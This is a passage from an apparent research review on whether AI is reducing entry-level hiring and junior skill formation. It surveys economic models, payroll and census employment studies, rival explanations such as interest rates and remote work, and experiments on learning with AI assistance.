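Firms in this model automate too many old tasks and create too few new ones. The best remedy is a pair of measures at one common rate: a tax on the profits from automated tasks, and a subsidy for what firms spend on maintaining and creating new tasks, including managers' pay. The rate depends on how much cheaper than a worker a machine must be before society gains from the switch. If that margin is κ, as a share of the worker's wage, then:

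tax rate = subsidy rate = 1 − (1 − κ)^(η − 1)

η is higher when buyers switch more easily between products. In the numerical example it is 4, so a margin of 10% would call for a tax and a subsidy of about 27%. A tax on the technology itself could backfire, because managers need it to create new tasks.

Afrouzi and colleagues prove that the best outcome is possible at these rates, but not that an economy already in the trap would get out. A tax office would also struggle to distinguish automation profits from spending on new tasks when a firm uses one AI system for both. The trap isn't inevitable, because the model can have just one outcome for each price if on-the-job learning matters little. Nobody has yet measured how close real economies are to having two outcomes.

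Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) find a similar trap in a model of shared knowledge rather than careers. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal of the model, explains the mechanism. People who work on a problem find an answer for themselves and also add a little to what everyone knows. AI agents can provide the answer without adding to this shared knowledge. If people make much less effort as a result, shared knowledge shrinks and the economy can settle at a low level of it. Beyond some point, more accurate AI then leaves people worse off.

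The result depends on how strongly people cut back their effort, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* describes as pivotal and unmeasured. The paper also disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, which no longer holds in fields where a computer can check the results. A 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is some evidence for the mechanism. But the decline would be less worrying if the missing posts were mostly easy questions the site had already answered.

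In this model, saving entry-level jobs helps only if juniors still do some of the thinking. The proposed remedy involves controlling how accurate the AI's information is, rather than taxing automation. According to the critical appraisal, this is politically infeasible, and better ways of collecting human knowledge that people have checked would be preferable.

### Telling the models apart

Falling junior employment fits several of these models, so it isn't enough to tell which one is right. Friebel and colleagues compared both pay and the ratio of junior to senior posts in American job advertisements from 2021–2022 and 2024–2025. In finance, the ratio fell sharply while the pay gap between junior and senior posts changed little, as their basic model predicts if AI speeds up learning. In accounting, the ratio hardly moved and the pay gap widened, as it would if AI mainly made seniors more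 productive. They treat these findings as descriptive rather than as a test of the model. The ratio also falls during a temporary hiring freeze, so it would have to stay low for years to show a permanent change.

The number of applicants per junior post could be more informative. It should fall if people are turning away from a career because the pay comes too late, as American students may recently have done with computer science, and rise if employers have cut posts. Testing Ide's mechanism would require records of who trains whom, because total employment can look healthy while juniors move to weaker mentors.

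Like Garicano and Rayo's calculations, all five models need human seniors, or at least human knowledge, to stay valuable.

| Model | Main assumption | Prediction | Can policy avoid the harm? | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friebel and colleagues | Firms hire juniors for the work that seniors can't do | A hiring freeze and a lost cohort, usually followed by recovery | Firms or governments could smooth hiring | Junior hiring rebounds as seniors become scarce |
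| Ide, 2026 version | Novices acquire the skill of the expert they work for | Higher output at first, then permanently slower growth | Yes, because experts ignore part of the value of training | Juniors move to weaker mentors while total junior employment holds |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | People learn from the tasks that machines don't do, and skilled managers create more tasks | Either fast learning or a lasting trap | Yes, with a tax and a subsidy at the same rate, though escape from the trap is uncertain | Similar industries with the same technology drift apart in learning, but not in profits |
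| Asriyan and colleagues | People choose careers partly by when the pay arrives | Weak automation lowers long-run output, while strong automation raises it | Only by making someone else worse off | Junior pay falls, senior pay rises and fewer people apply for each junior post |
| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | Human effort adds to shared knowledge and AI's answers don't | Shared knowledge can collapse if people cut their effort enough | Perhaps, by limiting AI's accuracy or collecting more human knowledge | People with better AI contribute much less new knowledge, even where junior jobs survive |

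## Employment data: is entry-level hiring falling because of AI?

Payroll data, government records and online résumés all indicate that since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations that AI could affect most. It is much less clear how much of the fall AI caused, because interest rates rose and remote work spread at roughly the same time, and both affected many of the same jobs.

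### The gap in payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work current AI could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had at the start. They have 89:

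shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

About half of the 19% shortfall is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so employers didn't cut 19% of these jobs. The shortfall was 15% in the data up to July 2025.

Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Total employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no general loss of jobs in these records.

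The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while layoffs played little part. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop in highly exposed occupations was no smaller than in those with little exposure. This fits Doeringer and Piore's account of ports of entry.

Base pay has hardly changed across age groups or levels of AI exposure. The model by Asriyan and colleagues predicts that junior pay will fall and senior pay will rise, but there is little sign of that so far. However, wages often adjust slowly, and the data leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in the highest-paid exposed jobs.

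The best clue to the mechanism comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, which separate conversations in which people hand a task over from those in which they get help doing it themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned toward handing tasks over, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more. The effect shrinks steadily with age. Use in which people got help with tasks had no such link with falling employment. Interest rates or remote work are unlikely to explain this pattern, though the usage data come from one company's product.

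Two of the authors' own checks weaken the case. Without controls, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The first check controls for the share of graduates in each occupation, which reduces the relative fall to 9 points. Exposure and degrees are so closely linked that no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. The 9-point estimate is better if graduate jobs suffered for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but it leaves out part of AI's effect if AI replaces graduates because it is good at what universities teach. The second check controls for education, interest rates and remote work together, and gives an estimate of 8 points with a margin of error that includes zero.

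The other check is to compare the two groups before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. They have since lost about 17 more points, which a simple return to normal would not explain. Still, difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would move in parallel without AI, and during the pandemic they did not.

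### Other records

ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer, and its payroll records overrepresent AI-exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll records, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero.

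The two sources nearly agree about professional, information and financial services, where exposed jobs fell behind less exposed ones by 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP payroll data. In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs grew faster than less exposed ones by 25 points in the survey but fell behind by 7 in the ADP data. Part of this disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey to account for migration. The fall looks real in white-collar business services, but the data don't support applying the 19% figure to the whole country.

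Government records that link workers to employers are a second source of evidence. Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, found an immediate and lasting drop in the hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds after ChatGPT appeared. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, their employment fell by 12% over ten quarters, mostly because of lower hiring. The paper compares industries instead of occupations, so a bank's cleaners count as exposed along with its analysts. The immediate timing is also slightly suspicious, since few companies had reorganized any work around ChatGPT in early 2023.

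Other countries have seen something similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, and that firms had also ended fewer contracts. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that the junior share of new hires across the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had dropped 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Depending on the country, hires into the lowest grade were 14–29% below the pre-pandemic average, while senior hires were 5–21% above it.

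### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, which may differ a lot from what employers use it for. Two groups of researchers therefore compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that hadn't, and got opposite results.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms, collected by the data company Revelio Labs. They searched the advertisements for words related to generative AI, then had a language model check whether each match was for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build the technology into the firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had adopted generative AI by this measure. They made up under 4% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

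Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters, and within six quarters it was down about 9% relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing. Since adopters are mostly large firms that may have had other problems, Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that affects both equally. They again found a relative decline in junior employment of about 9%.

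They also found that AI-exposed tasks were disappearing from adopting firms' advertisements for junior jobs but not senior ones. This fits their idea of seniority-biased technological change, in which technology lowers demand for juniors relative to seniors. The fall was largest among juniors from mid-tier universities.

Here too, the fall in junior hiring seems early for AI to have caused it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon, because not hiring someone is easier than laying them off later. If the firms expected too much of AI, the fall could prove temporary. But the early timing would also fit a different cause. For example, firms that had gone remote might have become less willing to hire juniors in particular, and comparing juniors with seniors would not control for that.

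*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of workers in Denmark to official monthly records of jobs, pay and hours. The survey covers 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark as well. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut more young workers, or hired fewer of them, than workplaces that didn't.

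The same study rules out average effects above 2% on earnings and recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release. That limit covers workers of all ages, though it is often quoted as if it applied to entry-level jobs. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why hours didn't change.

Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements reveal who uses AI, especially a tool as ordinary as a chatbot. They instead compare workplaces where employers promoted chatbots with workplaces where they did not, but about 40% of workers in the second group had used one at work anyway, so the groups differ less in chatbot use than they appear to. No comparison between adopters and other firms can detect job cuts by employers that have not adopted AI but lose business to competitors that use it.

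Both results could be correct. A firm that hires specialists to build AI into its work is probably changing more than one that gives its staff a chatbot and a training session. The Danish data also stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone. In France, Bergeaud and colleagues find no significant difference in total employment between heavy AI users and other firms, but a drop in junior jobs could easily go unnoticed in the total.

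### Interest rates and the hiring freeze

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue in EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* that young workers' troubles are a predictable result of the sharpest rise in rates in four decades. The Economist reports that they found job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations had fallen as steeply for senior jobs as for junior ones, and that the fall started before ChatGPT's release.

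An equal percentage cut in hiring reduces employment more among young workers than among older ones, because the young group relies more on new hires to maintain its size. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 and 1,000 in their forties. Each year, 300 of the young workers leave or grow too old for the group, 80 of the older workers leave, and new hires of the same ages replace them all. If employers cut hiring by 20% at every age, the young group shrinks by 60 people, or 6%, in a year, and the older group by 16, or 1.6%. A payroll study would then show a larger fall in employment among young workers, even though no employer had singled them out.

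This effect could also widen the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on hiring during those years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where the difference in starting age matters less.

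*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) responds more fully to the interest-rate argument. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and young workers in exposed jobs did worse than average whether or not the jobs were sensitive to rates. In the August paper, controlling for interest rates changes the estimated decline from 17.9 points to 17.8. This result is not decisive, because the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, and it doesn't separate young workers from older ones. It could easily miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software companies in 2022.

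Their better argument is that the gap kept growing through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. But they concede that when they control for firm-wide changes, the decline becomes clear only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks up to 2023 may account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses through mid-2025.

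A hiring freeze can also outlast the shock that started it. According to the trade publication Higher Ed Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which companies keep their staff but hire few new people. They attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to employers' growing demand for AI skills. Unlike AI doing the junior work, this demand raises the requirements for a first job without necessarily removing the job.

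### Remote work

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler treat a junior as an investment that depends on close supervision. In their model, with the terms renamed, a junior's value to the firm is:

value of a junior = (output − senior time used − wage + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (interest rate + promotion rate + quit rate)

A hypothetical junior produces $70,000 a year, uses $20,000 of senior time and earns $60,000, so the firm loses $10,000 a year on the junior's current work. But if 20% of juniors become senior each year and a senior is worth $200,000 to the firm, the chance of promotion adds $40,000 a year. With a 5% interest rate and 15% of juniors quitting each year, hiring the junior is worth $75,000 to the firm.

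If the team works from home, supervision might take $25,000 of senior time, and the promotion rate might drop to 15% because juniors learn more slowly. The value of hiring a junior would then fall to about $43,000. AI would reduce the same value by making the junior's output worth less. In theory, both could happen at once, so separating their effects requires data.

The effects of AI and remote work on entry-level hiring are hard to separate because the same jobs are highly exposed to both. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between AI exposure and remote-work exposure is 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are at the bottom.

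Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025, with remote-work exposure based on how many advertisements in each occupation offered it in 2021–2022. They estimated how far the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 for each standard deviation of exposure, first with one measure at a time and then with both together. The results for occupations within each state or region are:

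| Exposure | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| AI | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

Why AI's apparent effect shrinks so much follows from a standard formula for a missing variable:

AI estimate alone = AI effect + correlation × remote-work effect

The four estimates imply a correlation of about 0.65 in this sample. About 0.9 of the 1.34 points that AI seems to explain when considered alone would then be due to remote work. The remaining effect of AI is often too small to distinguish from zero. A comparison within firms gives nearly the same result, as the estimate for AI falls from 1.59 to 0.45 points.

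Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 with firms that hadn't, matching groups of jobs with similar exposure to both AI and remote work. At the firms that had advertised remote jobs, the junior share of hiring and the share of openings for people with little experience later fell by about one percentage point more.

A second study reaches a similar conclusion from unemployment. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimate that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. They argue that companies avoid hiring people who are hard to train at a distance. In jobs that people can do remotely, young workers' unemployment rate rose by one percentage point while that of older workers fell slightly, as Higher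 Ed Dive reports. In other jobs there was little gap between older and younger graduates, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Young and unemployed?*

The 64% figure is a share of a small rise. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from about 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, according to Particle's *Remote Work Explains Two‑Thirds of Rise in Young College‑Graduate Unemployment* (2026), so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. The 2022–2025 average also includes a period when AI could not have raised unemployment much, so we can infer little from it about 2026.

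In the Stanford payroll data, however, remote work explains little of the decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for it with Lambert and Schindler's measure, the decline in the most exposed occupations shrinks only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also find that young workers lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, where remote work can't have made training harder. When they copy Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can, AI exposure still predicts a falling junior share of new hires.

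The studies probably disagree because they use different data and define juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler get most of their hires from LinkedIn profiles and define a junior by the grade of the job, while the Stanford group uses payroll records and defines a junior by age. A 30-year-old who changes careers and takes an entry-level job is a junior only by Lambert and Schindler's definition. Nobody has yet applied both definitions to the same people.

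The joint estimates may also understate AI's effect. The remote-work measure reflects what employers actually offered, while the AI measure is a forecast of what the technology could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI measure and found that such errors would rarely produce this result, but the real errors may not be random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms which adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so the remote-work measure may partly capture AI use. Lambert and Schindler had no equally good measure of actual AI adoption to compare with it.

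Remote work is a convincing cause of part of the fall, especially the part that began before AI was very useful. It explains less well why the payroll gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, years after offices had closed and partly reopened. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out a strong effect of AI, and their data end in 2025. They also point out that remote work would be a less worrying cause than AI, since firms could fix much of the problem by managing juniors differently.

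### Why graduate unemployment has barely moved

If entry-level hiring has fallen so much, more graduates should be looking for work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate. It studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education, focusing on June to August, when many graduates start looking for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

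The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3% in the summer of 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It didn't rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or people of the same age without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching, the rate was nearly two points higher, but it still didn't increase significantly in 2026. They also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work was more available.

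Unemployment among new graduates looks worse in figures from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, which put it at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. The same labor market can look stable or alarming depending on the months and starting years compared. Raderman, in *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, notes that recent graduates have generally had higher unemployment than other workers since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

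Hiring in exposed occupations can fall without much effect on unemployment. Suppose 1,000 people graduate and employers offer them 60 fewer jobs in exposed occupations than the year before. If 40 of the 60 take other jobs, 10 go back to university and 10 keep looking, their unemployment rate rises by only about one percentage point. The payroll data show roughly this pattern. The 11% fall in exposed occupations reduced total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, but growth in other occupations offset most of that, so the total fell only 1.9%.

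For career ladders, the 40 people in other jobs matter as much as the 10 who are still looking. A would-be accountant who works in a shop counts as employed but isn't on the way to becoming a senior accountant. There isn't much sign that this is happening on a large scale, though. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly over the last three years.

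Measuring AI exposure by degree subject would help, because a graduate's degree stays the same whatever job they end up in. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) scored each subject by combining the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates usually entered before generative AI spread. Researchers can then follow everyone with an exposed degree, including those who never find work in their field.

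### Computer science students and customer support jobs

Students may already be reacting, since fewer of them are enrolling in computer science at American universities.

This will make future hiring data harder to interpret. Someone who chose another subject in 2026 won't appear as an unemployed programmer in 2030, so unemployment in the field could fall even if employers never restore the lost jobs. If Friebel and colleagues are right that hiring freezes lead to shortages of seniors, these students may also be leaving shortly before firms want juniors again.

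Customer support is a more direct test, because AI can handle many customers' questions without human help. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment has fallen substantially in exposed occupations, including customer support and software development. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbot use on the pay or hours of customer support staff by the end of 2024, though that result covers staff of all ages. Neither study covers the middle-income countries where call center work is a common first office job.

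### The studies compared

| Study | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll employment, ages 22–25 | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations by June 2026 | About half the effect disappears with a control for education, and a national survey shows a much smaller gap |
| Tucker | US hiring and employment, ages 22–24 | Employment down 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth | Measures exposure by industry and state, not occupation |
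| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior employment at US firms that adopted AI | Down about 9% after six quarters | One job advertisement defines an adopter, and the fall starts very early |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish pay, hours and employment | No effect above 2% on average pay or hours, and no larger fall in young workers at adopting workplaces | Ends in 2024, and many workers elsewhere also used chatbots |
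| Bergeaud and colleagues | French permanent hires of young people | Larger fall in exposed occupations | Compares adopting firms only by total employment |
| EIG | US job advertisements | Senior openings fell as much as junior ones, starting before ChatGPT | An equal fall in openings still hurts young workers more |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of hires in four countries | AI's effect shrinks by about 70% once remote work is included | No equally direct measure of actual AI use |
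| Emanuel and colleagues | US unemployment among young graduates | Remote work explains 64% of the rise | The rise is only about 0.6 points, averaged over 2022–2025 |
| Fairlie and Wu | US unemployment among graduates aged 22–25 | 7.3% in summer 2026, with no clear AI effect | Misses graduates who took jobs in other fields |

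## Experiments and fieldwork on how juniors learn and get hired

In the model by Friebel and colleagues, a profession can manage with fewer juniors if AI helps them qualify faster. It will take years to find out whether people who began their careers with AI qualify faster, but several experiments have tested what people can do without AI after working with it.

### Better work without more knowledge

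*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost. Some practiced with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

KQED reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. Pupils with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored about the same as them on the test.

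An employer who judges juniors by their finished work could make the same mistake as a teacher who looked only at the practice scores. Much research on AI at work also measures only the finished product. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 59 law students did drafting tasks much faster with GPT-4, with little change in quality. That result doesn't show whether the students would become better lawyers.

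Unaided skill matters little for a task that AI can always do reliably, but it matters more when someone has to notice that the AI is wrong. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites an experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. A simple skill can also be a step toward a harder one. For example, a lawyer who has never read a contract closely may not know what to ask about an AI's summary of it. Better AI reduces the need for unaided skill to catch errors in many routine tasks, but junior lawyers will still need that skill to learn harder ones for as long as clients need senior lawyers.

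### Customer support agents during an outage

The best evidence that people learn from AI on the job comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). The study covered 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company, which introduced an AI tool to different agents at different times. The tool suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore during chats with customers.

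Agents with the AI tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, and the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New agents started at about 1.8 problems an hour. Those with the tool reached 2.5 in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

The tool sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, which showed what agents could do without it. During large outages, their chats were still 15–25% shorter than before they got the tool. Agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before, but those who had used it for three months were. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

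These estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and they measure speed rather than whether the customer's problem was solved. The estimated gains also look a little too large. Chats were only 10–15% shorter when the tool was working, and learning alone can't easily explain why agents would be even faster without it. The chats during outages may have been easier, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge.

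Before the company introduced the AI tool, managers coached agents briefly each week and could review only a few of their conversations. The tool had learned from the company's best agents and offered beginners replies like theirs in every chat. It took over some of the teaching, but beginners still dealt with the customers and so got practice that they would not get if an AI answered customers by itself.

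### Programmers who finish without understanding

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that access to AI reduced how much programmers learned about a new library. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A random half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, as InfoQ reports, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

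The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves, which is probably how they learned this skill. Losing it is a problem because people need it to check code written by AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
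|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations throughout averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the higher scorers may have been more curious to begin with. The 86% figure comes from only two people.

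These programmers weren't beginners either. More than half had at least seven years of experience, and only four people had less than four years. The trial shows how people learn one new tool, which is a small part of becoming a senior programmer.

The assistant in that trial answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents edit a program directly, which leaves even less for the user to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe, using either an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

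All the students then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did only slightly better, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. That comparison is no longer randomized, because the agent affected whose first version was good. Still, the students knew they understood less, but preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

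### When AI helps people learn

In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, AI improved learning. At Middlebury College, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a five-question test taken without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. This gain was about a third of a question. A week later the difference was 3.9 points.

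Most of the students who used AI treated it as a tutor. Only 9% used it mainly to do the work for them, and the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than those of students who had never had it. So few did this partly because they knew their payment depended on how well they did, and finishing early gained them little. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, told their programmers to work as fast as possible and paid them each $150. A junior with a deadline probably has incentives closer to the programmers'.

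According to Yao, David Autor and colleagues found in a three-month trial, reported in 2026, that an AI drafting tool improved patent lawyers' work while they used it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who hadn't, but juniors on average did not. Juniors who had used it were more likely to score either well or poorly than juniors who hadn't, which Autor and colleagues interpret as AI speeding up learning for some and replacing it for others. If so, AI would widen the differences between juniors, which the average would hide.

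Yao looked for a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice looked more AI-assisted, because they solved more problems at the first attempt, improved more slowly. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain. The link was not significant among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds had filtered out people who let AI do their practice for them. But the study never observed AI use directly, and solving a problem at the first attempt can also be a sign of talent.

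Doctors distinguish between losing a skill and never acquiring it, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "deskilling" and "never-skilling". The best-known medical result concerns deskilling. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. It also can't show whether beginners would fail to learn the skill.

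Trials with medical trainees are more encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who practiced stitching with AI guidance based on experts' movements did better than a control group, even in sessions without the guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 trainee radiologists, in which those who learned with AI scored 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. A pilot study of nerve blocks, *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, found no significant difference in success rates. All three studies are small, and in each the AI helped trainees do the task themselves, whereas most AI at work is meant to complete the task.

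### From one hour to a career

Shen and Tamkin's trial lasted about an hour and quizzed programmers minutes after the task, so it can't show how AI affects skills over a longer period, such as the ten years a lawyer may take to become a partner. The programmers with AI might have caught up the next time they used Trio, or they might have fallen further behind because later skills build on earlier ones.

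Trials that give everyone the same tasks also leave out the effect of working faster:

total learning = learning per task × number of tasks

The AI group's quiz score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. If AI reduced learning per task by a quarter but let a junior do 50% more tasks, the junior would learn about 12% more in a year (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). This assumes that the junior learns as much from each extra task as from the others, and that the employer gives the extra tasks to juniors. The customer support agents handled more chats, which may be one reason they learned.

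The tools in these trials, built on models from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, are also much weaker than current ones. A better model can explain more, but it also makes people more tempted to hand over the whole task. The researchers also gave every participant something to do. In a real workplace, seniors decide what juniors do, and new technology may change that decision.

### Surgeons who no longer need a second pair of hands

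Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) compared robotic with traditional surgery at five hospitals over two years and included interviews with surgeons at 13 more. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so residents (doctors training in a specialty) assist and gradually take over more of the operation. Beane explains in Robohub that the robot largely removes that need. Letting a resident take the controls then makes the operation slower and perhaps riskier, with no immediate benefit to the senior surgeon. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got 10 to 20 times less practice.

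A few residents became competent anyway by specializing in robotic surgery unusually early, practicing on simulators and with videos, and finding chances to operate with little supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning because it broke the profession's training rules and hospitals tolerated it for its results. It worked for too few residents to replace the normal route, and patients bear some of the risk when a resident is barely supervised.

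The hospitals were still hiring residents, so the problem would not have appeared in employment data. Step 2 of the argument, in which fewer people become senior, can therefore happen without step 1. Beane studied one make of robot, mostly in urology, and his evidence covers residents' practice, not how well they operated later in their careers. But a partner who can produce a draft with AI in ten minutes has the same reason as the surgeon not to wait for a junior's version.

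### Feedback from the next desk

Juniors also learn from comments on their work, and those comments take up seniors' time. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, measured both at a large American online retailer, where engineers must have colleagues review their code before it goes live. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, only the teams in one building lost the proximity they had, so the researchers could compare the two groups using difference-in-differences.

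While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 24% more comments on their code than engineers on split teams. Most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed, a relative loss of about 1.5 comments per program. The loss was about 2.5 for engineers under 29 and 3.7 for women. Comments from people outside the team didn't change in the same way, so the advantage probably didn't arise because these teams wrote code that needed more review.

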